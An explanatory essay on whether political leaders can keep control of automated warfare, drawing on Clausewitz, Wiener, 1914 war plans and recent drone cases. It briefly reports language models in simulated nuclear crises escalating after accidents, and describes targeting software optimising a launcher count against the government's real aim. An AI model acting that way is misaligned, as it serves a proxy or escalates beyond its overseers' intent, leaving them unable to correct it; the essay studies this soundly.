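# Political control of automated warfare at machine speed

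## What do armed forces now leave to machines, and what is the danger?

Automated warfare is the use of machines to find, choose or attack targets with little or no human action at the moment of firing. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can track and shoot down an incoming missile unaided. Armed forces now delegate many more tasks, often to artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that recognises a truck in a video feed, ranks targets or drafts a plan of attack. An "automated system" here is any machine to which a force has delegated detecting, recommending, choosing or firing, from the ship's gun to the planning tool.

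Governments use force for a political aim, such as a withdrawal or a ceasefire on stated terms. Political control is the ability of political leaders to start, limit, redirect and stop that force in time for it to matter. Doing so in time is the hard part because automated systems can operate at machine speed, acting and responding too fast for a person to judge each step and far faster than any cabinet works.

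### From the cabinet room to the gun

Suppose a prime minister orders the navy to keep a strait open to merchant ships without getting into a war with the country on the far shore, and leaves the means to her admirals. The officer in command at sea turns her order into a patrol area and rules of engagement (instructions on when crews may fire), and uses software to sort several hundred radar contacts into dangerous and harmless. A ship's captain then decides which headings, speeds and heights will count as an attack, and whether the ship's defences may fire automatically on anything that meets those criteria. If they may, the system detects contacts, checks them against the criteria, aims and fires.

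Each step down the chain of command conveys less of political leaders' wish to avoid a war. The machine receives only a few numbers that someone hoped would amount to the same thing, and may have entered days earlier.

Automated systems differ in how much a person can still do at the last step. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out the usual categories. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for approval before it acts. Scharre's example of such a weapon is the HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar emissions. A person picks the radar to destroy, and the missile goes after that one.

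With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. The Phalanx gun on ships can run this way, as can Aegis, which links a warship's radar to its missiles, and the land-based Patriot air-defence battery. In automatic mode, each fires at whatever meets its preset criteria while an operator watches and can veto. Crews can also run Aegis and Patriot with a person approving every launch, so whether a human is on the loop depends on the mode as much as on the weapon.

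A human out of the loop has no part in what happens after switching the system on. The Israeli-made Harpy, for example, circles over a wide area and dives on radars it finds there. Whoever launches it chooses the region and the kind of target, but learns which radar it attacked only afterwards, if at all. A weapon doesn't have to be sophisticated to leave humans out of the loop, since a landmine does so without a computer.

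A veto can also give less control than it seems to. Scharre compares it to the steering wheel of a self-driving car, which is useful to an attentive person in a slow car but gives a distracted person at highway speed in dense traffic only "the illusion of control".

### Software that recommends

Decision-support systems fall outside this classification because they don't fire weapons. They gather information and recommend actions to a commander, who keeps formal authority. So far, AI has affected the scale of killing most through these systems. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) gives figures for two of them. Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza, reportedly produced a database of about 37,000 potential human targets. Maven, an American system, has helped to generate more than 1,000 targets a day. In the first 100 hours of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran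 in February 2026, more targets were attacked than the coalition against Islamic State had bombed in six months.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, around the clock. A staff can share the work, but somebody still has to look at each target. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias.

On the opening day of that war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 156 people, most of them children. A US inquiry found that the school was still flagged as part of the military compound next door, years after the two had separated, and officials blamed the outdated data rather than the technology. If they are right, Minab is less evidence of AI error than of how an outdated record can lead to a strike when the people handling it do not check it.

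### Three ways a conflict can grow

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is usually classified by what people intended, and RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) classified cases from the First World War to Somalia this way. The Forge, the Australian Defence College's online journal, describes an example of each kind involving drones or automated defences.

*Deliberate* escalation is escalation that somebody intended. On 10 February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israel shot it down. Israel's leaders judged that shooting it down would not be enough to deter another attempt, so they chose to bomb the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, Israel struck air defences and military positions near Damascus, and the exchange continued until Russia intervened.

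*Inadvertent* escalation happens when an intended act has an unforeseen effect. In June 2019 Iran deliberately shot down a Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. The Iranians seem to have expected that shooting down an aircraft with nobody aboard would change little between the two countries. President Trump ordered a strike on Iran in reply, cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and turned to cyber-attacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries instead.

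*Accidental* escalation begins with an act that nobody intended. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, in the Persian Gulf, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The captain meant to fire at a fighter, not an airliner. The Forge attributes the mistake to the ship's Aegis system, but the US Navy's own inquiry found that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Iranian leaders believed the attack was deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. But Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later, so the worst possible escalation did not happen.

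The same cases show how differently the clocks run.

| Who or what responds | Typical time | An actual case |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic ship defence | Seconds | A missile skimming the waves leaves a ship 30 to 90 seconds in all |
| Operator or captain | Minutes | USS Vincennes, 1988: about 3 minutes 40 seconds from the captain's first notice of a possible threat to his decision to fire |
| President or cabinet | Hours to days | Global Hawk, 2019: about a day from the loss of the drone to the cancelled strike |

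Because of the Earth's curvature, a radar 20 metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is roughly 28 kilometres away. Just below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 90 seconds; at three times that speed, it takes about 30. Navies automated these defences because a captain who took as long to decide as the captain of the Vincennes did would be too late to stop the missile.

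If a machine needs five seconds to detect a threat and respond, it can do so about 17,000 times during a day of deliberation in the capital. No ship carries that many missiles, so ammunition sets a crude limit on what can happen while ministers talk. This limit is weaker for cheap drones that arrive in waves.

### How things stand in late 2026

In Ukraine, the war with the most drones, full autonomy is still the exception. Both sides use machine vision at scale only for the last stretch of an attack, when the drone locks on to a target an operator has already chosen. This account comes from Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the independent Russian outlet's digest of a New York Times investigation. Two reported attacks involved more autonomy than this.

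The earlier one took place in mid-2024 between Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, and became public only in June 2026. Ukrainian forces sent out ten quadcopters to attack whatever they found, with no operator link or video feed. Their supplier, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, called this "Terminator mode" and described the test to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the evidence for deaths is what piloted drones showed when they flew over afterwards: "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

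The evidence is thin because it rests on the word of Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, and nobody watched the attacks. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, since Ukraine officially fields no such weapons. Ukrainian rules forbid drones to select human targets on their own in the final stage of an attack, though officials at the same press event spoke of talks with manufacturers about loosening those rules. Something of the kind probably happened, but later accounts that present the deaths as established go beyond what Kokhanovskyy could have known.

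The evidence is better for Zaporizhzhia, where on 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian investigators told the New York Times that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for receiving an operator's commands. On board, a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, held unencrypted terrain images and code that listed the kinds of object to attack. Operators had apparently programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and left the software to choose the final target, probably a propane tank. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a building and blew up short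 of its target.

Nvidia confirmed the make of the computer from photographs but could not confirm what the computer did. That part of the account depends on Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is a party to the war. Meduza also points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article; the reporters saw two others. Still, a drone with no antenna and no radio signal has no obvious way of taking orders in flight. The drone that killed the three people had missed a tank, and the evidence does not show that a machine chose to kill them.

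Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine is running tests of its own in Crimea.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordering the US armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, remove "unnecessary barriers" to fielding it quickly and give their staff the most advanced commercial models without delay. In May, eight leading AI companies agreed to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command.

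The order does not authorise taking people out of the loop. It requires systems that respect the chain of command and gives the Pentagon ninety days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons. It also requires "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed. Scharre's idea of effective control is similar but also includes time, which the order's definition does not mention. For Scharre, a key element of the risk is the time between when a system starts to go wrong and when somebody can correct it.

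### What could go wrong

Scharre calls the harm a failing system can do in that interval its damage potential. It grows with the rate of fire, the ammunition on board and the area the weapon can reach. Because identical systems share identical flaws, a force has to add up the potential damage across all of them. Scharre is writing about weapons that malfunction, but governments can also lose political control when every machine works as intended, if two sides' systems respond to each other faster than either government can follow. Writers on the subject call this a "flash war", after the flash crash, the sudden stock-market plunge of 2010.

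No such war has happened, and there are reasonable grounds to doubt that one will. According to a CNAS analysis (2024), truly inadvertent wars are rare, and few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation. The cancelled strike of 2019 fits that record, but Trump had about a day to change his mind and used nearly all of it. Leaders in the past usually had that much time, so the record may be a poor guide to warfare at machine speed.

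Much of the public argument about these weapons is about whether a given strike is lawful, not whether political leaders remain in control. Moffett thinks that treating every fuel container as a target is probably a war crime. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, given that the operators had selected a category of target and not a victim. Courts may have to answer that. But a strike can be a crime without any loss of political control. Russia had chosen to send drones against the city, and nothing suggests that it lost the ability to stop.

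Leaders can also lose control of the fighting when every shot is lawful. In the prime minister's strait, two fleets might each fire only in self-defence, at what threatened them, and be fighting the war she had told them to avoid before she had heard of the first shot. The danger is that force keeps growing, or takes a direction nobody chose, before the leaders who ordered it can correct it.

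## Why did Clausewitz think war stays under political control?

The best-known argument that leaders can correct a war already under way comes from Carl von Clausewitz's *On War*. Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon, died in 1831 with the book unfinished, and his widow Marie published it from his papers. Scholars generally take its opening chapter, "What is War?", as his latest thinking. Clausewitz presents the chapter's famous line, that war continues policy by other means, as a conclusion, though people often quote it as a definition. His argument for it depends on some facts about time.

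He starts by arguing the opposite.

### Why war ought to run to extremes

Clausewitz defines war as "an act of violence intended to compel our opponent to fulfil our will" (J. J. Graham's 1873 translation). He pictures two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other, and identifies three ways in which each side's efforts increase the other's, which he calls reciprocal actions.

The first concerns violence. A side that uses force unsparingly will beat one that holds back, so neither can risk holding back. The second concerns each side's aim. As long as my enemy can fight, he may defeat me and dictate terms, so I am safe only once I have disarmed him, and he reasons the same way about me. The third concerns effort. An enemy's power to resist is the product of his means and the strength of his will. I can roughly count his means, but I can only guess at his will from the strength of his motives.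 So I raise my effort until I think it will overpower him, and he does the same.

This reasoning applies whatever the war is about. Two states quarrelling over fishing rights would fight as hard as two states fighting for survival, because the aim of disarming the enemy has replaced their original aims.

Writers often call this imagined war "absolute war". Bassford (2022), in *Clausewitz's Categories of War and the Supersession of 'Absolute War'*, warns against this. By his count, Clausewitz refers to absolute war nineteen times in *On War*, all but two in Book VIII and none in Book I. In the first half of Book VIII, which Bassford thinks is older, absolute war is something Napoleon achieved or very nearly did, and a model for other commanders. The war of Book I, which Bassford calls "ideal war", is an abstraction that no army could reach. Other scholars, including Hew Strachan and Jon Sumida,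 treat the two as one idea. The difference matters for automated warfare because a weapon might help a general fight more like Napoleon without creating the conditions in which politics would no longer influence war.

### Why real wars fall short

In section 6, Clausewitz sets out three conditions under which a real war would go to the extreme, and he denies that any of them holds. The first is that the war breaks out suddenly, with no connection to the two states' earlier dealings. The second is that it comes down to a single decision, or several at the same moment. The third is that its result is complete in itself, so that no estimate of the political situation afterwards influences how either side fights.

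Clausewitz thought that states at war already know something about each other. Each can judge what the other will do next from what it is doing now, so neither has to assume the worst. He also thought that war takes time to spread.

A state also cannot use all its resources at once. It can send all its mobile troops into action together, but it cannot use all its fortresses, rivers and population at the same time, and allies often join only after the war has begun. People who expect a second chance to win do not put their full effort into the first. When one side holds something back, even out of weakness, the other has a reason to hold back too, so in practice the mutual reaction lowers the effort that it was supposed to raise in theory.

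As for the result, a beaten state often regards its defeat as a passing misfortune that later politics may put right.

Once the pressure towards the extreme weakens, the political aim again determines how much effort each side makes. The less one government demands, the less the other will resist, and the less either needs to do. Clausewitz does not think effort reliably matches the aim in this way. Between two peoples who are already hostile, he says, a trifling quarrel can produce "a perfect explosion".

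### Why armies stop fighting

In sections 12 to 19, Clausewitz asks why fighting ever pauses. If a commander will be stronger in four weeks, he should wait, but his enemy should attack today for the same reason. Whoever has the advantage, one side should always be attacking, and a war should continue without a break. In Book III, Clausewitz compares a war that followed this reasoning to a wound-up clock running down.

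Clausewitz thought that continuous military action would push war back toward the extreme. It would inflame feelings, and each act would affect what followed more directly and so be more dangerous. But he found that armies in military history had stood still most of the time.

Clausewitz thought fighting pauses partly because defence is stronger than attack. A commander whose enemy will be stronger in four weeks would like to be attacked now, but he may not gain by attacking, since he may be strong enough to hold a hill but too weak to take one. If the enemy is also too weak to attack, both sides wait.

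Ignorance also causes delay. A commander has only uncertain reports about the enemy, so he may wait even when he has the advantage. Clausewitz admits that bad information could just as well cause a rash attack, but he thinks it causes delay more often because people are more inclined to overestimate an enemy than to underestimate him. In Book III, he adds that fear of danger and responsibility makes ordinary commanders slow.

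Pauses give commanders time to correct mistakes. The slower the war, the less a general needs to guard against every disaster by striking with all his force.

Clausewitz was explaining why pauses happen, not recommending them. At the end of Book VIII, he warns an attacker who means to overthrow his enemy that each pause gives the enemy "fresh chances". He also defends Napoleon's march on Moscow in 1812 against critics who thought it too fast. A pause hinders a commander in a hurry to win but helps a government that may want to reconsider, and faster weapons favour the commander.

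### The exploding mine

In section 23, Clausewitz argues that policy can continue to guide a war, as far as the forces it has released permit, because real war comes in pulses of varying strength and always lasts "long enough to admit of influence being exerted on it in its course". If war were the perfect discharge of force that pure theory describes, it would replace the policy that started it as soon as it began. It would be like a mine, which can explode only in the direction prepared for it. Clausewitz says that many people had thought of war this way and that they were badly wrong.

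Clausewitz's claim is about the political control that leaders exercise after fighting has begun. A mine is under a different kind of political control, because somebody chose beforehand where to bury it. The same is true of the Harpy drone, whose operators make all their choices before launch.

That kind of political control needs time. Clausewitz says so only in passing, probably because he had no reason to doubt that leaders would have enough. In Book VIII he wants armies in separate theatres to pursue their own objectives without worrying about their neighbours. If their movements clash, he writes, "a remedy can always be applied in time by the supreme authority". He could reasonably say "always" when orders travelled by horse, because armies moved no faster than the orders did. Leaders need to learn what has happened, decide what to do and get an order through before the next act they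 might want to prevent. Radio has made sending the order almost instantaneous, but deciding still takes about as long as it did in 1812.

Leaders need time to keep political control of a war, at least for any decision they have not made in advance. But time alone does not guarantee control, since the leaders of July 1914 had weeks and still lost it.

In Book VIII, chapter 6B, Clausewitz describes what leaders use that time for. Saunders, in *Logic and Grammar*, quotes his remark about war from the now-standard translation by Michael Howard and Peter Paret: "Its grammar, indeed, may be its own, but not its logic." Grammar means the rules of fighting well, such as massing troops and keeping them supplied, and a minister who ignores those rules will lose battles. Logic means the purpose of the fighting, which comes from policy. Clausewitz wanted the commander-in-chief to sit in the cabinet so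 that ministers would understand what the army could do. According to Saunders, Helmuth von Moltke, who later ran the Prussian general staff, held instead that policy must never interfere in the conduct of the war itself.

### What machine speed changes

Clausewitz gives six reasons why real wars stay short of the extreme, three in his replies to section 6 and three in his account of pauses. Machine speed affects some of them more than others.

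| What restrains real wars, according to Clausewitz | What machine speed does to it |
|---|---|
| The two states know each other | Little, though a machine's act is a poorer guide to what its government intends |
| Neither can use all its forces at once | Little for a whole country, a good deal for the missiles and drones already in range |
| Defeat is seldom final | Nothing |
| Defence is stronger than attack | Depends on the weapon |
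| Commanders wait when they know too little | Removes the hesitation, unless somebody programs a delay |
| People dread danger and responsibility | Removes the dread at the moment of firing; whoever switches the system on may still feel it |

The conditions in section 6 are still far from being met. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that if several sides have policies of automatic retaliation, a false alarm could grow into full-scale war before people can intervene. Outside a nuclear exchange, this is doubtful, because a full-scale war needs factories, conscripts and allies, and software cannot bring those into action in an afternoon. A smaller exchange could still do a lot of political damage. Ministers might wake to find two ships sunk and the public demanding revenge. They would have plenty of time to choose a response, but all their options would be worse than the ones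 they had the night before.

Machine speed has a greater effect on the causes of pauses. A machine feels no dread, and although it may be as badly informed as a general, it will not wait for that reason unless its designers have programmed it to. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models in simulated nuclear crises sometimes kept going after accidents that neither side could distinguish from deliberate moves.

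*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) suggests that automated data processing could let national leaders make far better sense of a cluttered battlefield. That would prevent some mistaken attacks, but if Clausewitz is right, it would also prevent some mistaken waiting. In his puzzle about the four weeks, both commanders know everything, and for that reason they should never stop fighting.

Whether defence remains stronger than attack depends on the machines. An automatic gun that shoots down missiles helps the defender, but a swarm of cheap drones that exhausts the gun's ammunition helps the attacker. An editor's note in the English text of *On War* points out that Clausewitz wrote before long-range weapons. If firing first brings a large advantage, waiting becomes dangerous for both sides. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* warns that leaders who believe their regime or nuclear command is at risk may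 escalate pre-emptively.

Fast engagements need not add up to a fast war. Clausewitz says that in the older wars over minor interests, troops were inactive for nine-tenths of their time under arms. If a war of that sort lasted ten months, with one month of fighting, and machines did all that fighting in an hour, the war would still last nine months. To make the war itself fast, armies would also have to spend less time waiting for ammunition, reinforcements, allies and orders, and physical limits make the first two waits hard to shorten.

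*A Stable Nuclear Future?* takes the opposite view, arguing that faster decisions by individual machines could add up to a faster tempo for whole operations. It reports that some Chinese scholars expect a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves faster than humans can make decisions. This could happen if machines also decide when the next engagement begins. Suppose two ships in the prime minister's strait exchange fire for forty seconds. With equally fast guns, the time before the next engagement depends on the rule for joining in. If no other ship may join in without an order from the admiral, the prime minister may have hours before anything else happens. If every ship in both fleets is in automatic mode and treats a nearby launch as an attack on itself, the second engagement starts before the first is over.

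Automation could even lengthen wars. Hoffman points out in *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* that a country can sustain a long war more easily when fewer of its own people die. Its leaders would then have more time to reconsider the war, but the lower death toll would give them less reason to do so.

### Does AI change the nature of war?

Military writers usually distinguish war's character, the constantly changing way people fight it, from its nature, which is what makes it war. Hoffman (winter 2017–18) lists three parts of that nature: war is violent, it sets opposing wills against each other, and politics drives it. The list draws on a passage at the end of Clausewitz's first chapter that describes war as a "wonderful trinity" of passion, chance and political reason.

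The traditional view is that no machine can take war out of political control. *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (Compagnoni, 2023) summarises a recent version by Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which AI is a tool that compresses timeframes but cannot make complex decisions. In this version, AI has human biases and works on human problems, and war is a human activity whose course people will always be able to choose. The claim about complex decisions is now the least convincing, because armed forces use software that drafts plans of attack. The claim about choice assumes what Clausewitz took care to argue for. People can choose the course of a war if they have time to, and compressed timeframes might take that time away.

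Compagnoni thinks Alloui-Cros was probably right about the AI of early 2023, but then considers a more general AI that matches or far surpasses human ability. As a commander, such an AI might calculate the outcome of a battle and see no need to fight it. Clausewitz mocked this idea of war as "a kind of algebraic action" because he thought passion would always upset the calculations. Compagnoni concedes that even this AI could not have perfect knowledge, and his discussion is openly speculative. He also writes that a government can program an unconscious system to stay within the limits of its policy, but that policy will still have a smaller role once the conflict has started. This point doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence, so it also applies to the mine discussed earlier and to a ship's gun from 1980.

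Others think that AI is already different in kind from earlier weapons. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, said in 2017 that he was coming to believe AI would change the nature of war. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that earlier tools changed only what armed forces could do, whereas AI also affects what they decide to do. In Clausewitz's terms, AI would affect the logic of war as well as its grammar. This worry has little to do with speed, because a planning tool that took a week to give advice could still shift a government's aims if ministers got into the habit of accepting that advice.

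Hoffman's answer falls between these positions. He expects war to remain politically directed violence, but with weaker political direction as governments delegate their responses to lower levels to keep up with faster attacks. This seems right, and it makes the dispute over the word "nature" less important than it looks, because a government can lose nearly all control of one engagement while the war as a whole stays thoroughly political. Strachan goes further in *A Clausewitz for Every Season* (The American Interest, 2007), arguing that war's inner nature is violence and does not include being a political instrument. If he is right, a war that escaped its government's control would lose the government's restraint but keep the same nature.

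Echevarria (2013), in *Does War Have its Own Logic After All?*, doubts that governments kept war under political control even at the pace of the 1940s. He accuses Cold War strategists such as Bernard Brodie of inconsistency, because they held that war has no logic of its own yet urged leaders to do all they could to stop it escalating. He cites the American experience of the Second World War. A strategy of wearing down Japan and Germany required enormous production, including about 303,000 aircraft by the war's end, and the government set up 57 new agencies to manage the economy. President Roosevelt invaded North Africa in 1942 because his forces were not ready to cross the Channel. He had demanded unconditional surrender, but the terms softened for Italy and Japan, largely to save lives and resources. At the Yalta conference in February 1945, he put the immediate military value of the Soviet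 alliance ahead of longer-range American purposes.

Much of this fits Clausewitz better than Echevarria allows. Clausewitz writes in section 23 that the political aim "must accommodate itself to the nature of the means". A president who postpones an invasion because he lacks landing craft is adapting his plans to his means, but he still makes the decision. Roosevelt could also overrule military convenience, as with the Doolittle raid on Japan in April 1942, which achieved little militarily but greatly raised American morale. Yalta is harder to reconcile with Clausewitz, because there the needs of the war displaced the purposes it was supposed to serve. By then the United States had been at war for more than three years, so the problem was not a lack of time to think.

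## How can an automated system stop serving the aim it was given?

At Yalta, Roosevelt's longer-range purposes gave way to the needs of the war, although nobody had disobeyed an order. An automated system can also stop serving a government's aim without disobeying an order or malfunctioning. It may pursue a numerical target that somebody chose to stand in for the aim. The government may change its aim after giving the order. Plans made in advance may leave leaders no way to do what they now want. One side's restraint may have no effect if nobody on the other side notices it. Each of these problems leaves evidence that leaders could look for.

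### A number in place of the aim

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, pointed out that draughts programs that adjusted their strategy in the light of past games could beat the people who had written them after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He was replying to people who thought that nothing could come out of a machine that its makers had not put in, so that they could always correct it.

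Wiener expected armies to use learning programs to decide when to press the button in a "push-button war". Such a program could not learn from real wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them to train it, and weapons change too quickly for old wars to be a good guide. It would have to learn from war games, in which people write the rules for winning. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" while the country loses everything it cares about, including its survival.

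Any badly written order can fail to serve its aim, but Wiener thought speed made this risk much worse. He imagined the owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsold bottles have bankrupted him. He could have stopped the factory at any point in those months, but he didn't know he needed to. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because he can't sense his body's position. He wrote that if people can't interfere with a fast machine before it finishes, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

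A small example shows how the imitation gets in. Suppose the country on the far shore of the prime minister's strait has put 40 missile launchers on an island. She wants them withdrawn by agreement, and talks have begun. Her navy's planning software ranks plans by how many launchers each would destroy, since satellites can count launchers. It compares two plans, with invented figures:

| | Heavy strike | Limited strike |
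|---|---|---|
| What the navy does | Hits every launcher it can find, and the island's only harbour | Hits the launchers nearest the shipping lane, spares the harbour and stops for two days |
| Launchers destroyed | 30 | 8 |
| Chance of an agreed withdrawal | 20% | 60% |

The software recommends the heavy strike over the limited one, by 30 to 8. The prime minister would choose the limited strike, which triples her chance of getting what she wants, because the heavy strike would destroy the harbour the garrison needs to sail home.

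An engineer might suggest adding the withdrawal to the score. If each launcher destroyed is worth one point and a withdrawal is worth *w* points, the heavy strike scores 30 + 0.2*w* and the limited strike 8 + 0.6*w*. The limited strike scores higher only if 0.4*w* is more than 22, so *w* must be more than 55. The island has only 40 launchers, so a withdrawal has to count for more than destroying all of them. That may well be right, but it is a foreign policy judgement, and the person entering the value is probably not the minister responsible for such judgements. The 20% and 60% chances of withdrawal are also guesses, because nobody has records of enough similar talks to estimate them. These difficulties may tempt the engineer to leave the withdrawal out and count only launchers.

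A score that is right at the start of a war can also be wrong by the end. The draughts programs Wiener described were clumsy at finishing off an opponent because most of them valued the pieces the same way throughout the game. A navy that begins by destroying launchers may later need to leave the enemy a way out. An automated sell order in May 2010 had a similar flaw, since it followed trading volume and ignored price.

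Leaders could notice this drift when the system's score improves but the outcome they want gets no closer. If the count of destroyed launchers goes from 8 to 20 to 30 while the garrison stays where it is and the other side's negotiators go home, the count no longer measures progress toward the aim. Ministers will see this only if somebody reports on the talks alongside the targeting. They would also need to see the plans that the software ranked lower, because otherwise the prime minister will never learn that a limited strike was an option. An officer who approves the top-ranked plan is little help if he has no time to look at the alternatives.

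### An order that outlives its purpose

Even a well-specified aim can go out of date. Leys calls this the "Battle of New Orleans" problem in a 2020 law journal article, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*. On 8 January 1815, British troops attacked an American force near New Orleans. British and American negotiators had signed a peace treaty at Ghent two weeks earlier, but the news was still crossing the Atlantic.

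The commanders at New Orleans were still legally at war, so Leys is not quite right that the battle took place in peacetime. Under the treaty, the fighting would stop only when both governments had ratified it, and the US Senate did not approve it until 16 February. But negotiators for both sides had already agreed to restore the previous borders, so the two armies were fighting over a dispute that was almost settled.

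If a machine is instructed to "stop when the war ends", that could mean when a peace treaty is signed, when it is ratified, or at the hour named in a ceasefire. Someone has to choose which event counts, and word that it has happened then has to reach the weapon.

Leys's modern example is the CAPTOR, an American naval mine that listens for submarines and releases a torpedo at them. He imagines that one of these mines, laid in an important shipping lane, loses contact with headquarters before a ceasefire. An enemy warship approaches and the mine attacks it. The other side concludes that the promise to hold fire was worthless, and the peace talks may collapse.

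Armed forces want autonomy partly so that weapons can keep working when contact fails, which limits the obvious remedy of keeping them in contact. CODE, an American research programme, set out to let groups of drones work together where an enemy has cut off satellite navigation and communications. The Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia went further. They had no antennas for receiving commands, so there was no control link for an enemy to jam and no way for their own side to call them back.

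Even if an order to stop reaches an automated system, the system may reject it as fake. After 1945, some Japanese soldiers on remote Pacific islands fought on because they hadn't heard that the war was over, and others because they didn't believe it. Hiroo Onoda, in the Philippines, dismissed the news as an enemy trick and gave up only in 1974, when his old commanding officer came to relieve him of duty. Designers can make a weapon reject any stop order it can't verify, so that the enemy can't stop it with a fake one, but it may then reject a genuine order too.

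Leaders can detect this problem by comparing when they last changed the aim with when each weapon last confirmed its instructions. Any weapon whose confirmation is older than the change is still operating under the previous aim. This check requires only a clock and an accurate list of weapons. For weapons that cannot receive orders, the list shows how many are still deployed and how long they can remain active, which may be hours for a drone but months for a mine.

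### A plan with no alternative

Sometimes leaders learn of a change early enough to respond and give a new order at once, but are told that nobody can carry it out. This happened in Berlin on 1 August 1914.

Germany's war plan sent most of the army west, to defeat France before Russia could assemble its forces. On 1 August 1914, the German ambassador in London reported that Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, would guarantee French neutrality. According to HistoryNet, Grey had made no such offer, and the Germans had misinterpreted some vague words. Kaiser Wilhelm II, overjoyed, called back Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, who was leaving with the signed mobilisation order, and told him that Germany could now fight only Russia. Moltke, whose uncle of the same name had wanted policy kept out of the conduct of war, refused to turn the army round because, in the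 words HistoryNet gives him, its deployment "cannot be improvised".

The general staff had kept a plan for sending the main army east but stopped updating it in 1913. Whether the army could have turned east anyway is disputed. Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the staff's railway section, later argued in a book that the trains could have taken most of the army there by mid-August.

Moltke also had little reason to look hard for a way of fighting on one front, because he thought a war on two was inevitable. In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, a memorandum to the chancellor dated 29 July, Moltke (1914) pressed for mobilisation against Russia and accepted that France would probably join in. The Kaiser was in a weak position to argue with him, because he considered himself a soldier but deferred to "actual soldiers" in military decisions (1914-1918-online, *Civilian and Military Power*).

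The Kaiser did get a short delay by halting the troops who were about to enter Luxembourg. Another telegram that night cleared up the mistake, and he let Moltke go ahead. Since Grey had never made the offer, Moltke's refusal did Germany no harm that day. An army that could turn round because of one telegram might have left the country open to a French attack.

Some historians have concluded that military timetables caused the war in 1914. A. J. P. Taylor called it "war by timetable", and Barbara Tuchman wrote that leaders tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". In *New Light on 1914?*, a debate on the war's origins (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg explains why he doubts this account. He suspects that it has always appealed to people because it frees the politicians from blame.

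He argues that the politicians knew the risks. On 24 and 25 July, Russian ministers agreed on far-reaching preparations for mobilisation and hoped to keep them secret. They would not have needed secrecy if they had thought the preparations harmless. He is also struck by how little thought governments had given to the terms of a settlement. Austria wanted satisfaction from Serbia, Russia wanted Serbia to keep its sovereignty, and hardly anyone had worked out how to satisfy both demands.

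Above all, Trachtenberg argues that military measures prompted the diplomacy they later cut short. Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, had supposed that Russia was bluffing. On 29 July he learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria, which frightened him into negotiating. At three the next morning he demanded that the Austrians accept a negotiated solution. Russia's general mobilisation on 30 July then ended the chance of a settlement. Trachtenberg therefore calls the argument that mobilisation cut diplomacy short "largely correct", but warns against taking it too far.

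Other evidence supports him. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, governments in the last days of the crisis gave up the military advantage of a sudden strike so that they could claim to be defending themselves. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, insisted on keeping his troops ten kilometres behind the border so that a stray incident would not make France look like the aggressor.

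Trachtenberg seems right about what caused the war, but his argument does not resolve the Kaiser's difficulty. Politicians chose to risk a war, but by 1 August the plan had largely determined that it would begin with an attack on France, whatever had started the quarrel.

Automation could make war plans easier to change. Moltke's staff needed many months to draw up a railway schedule, whereas planning software might produce a new one in an afternoon. But the software can't bring back drones that have already left, or refill magazines. If a ship's automatic mode already has permission to fire on anything that meets its criteria, the ship may have fired all its missiles before a minister asks for a milder response.

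The warning sign is that a leader asks for a smaller or different operation and is told, as Moltke told the Kaiser, that it doesn't exist or that preparing it would take longer than the crisis will last. Leaders can ask before a crisis, as the Kaiser could have in 1913, when his generals let the eastern plan lapse.

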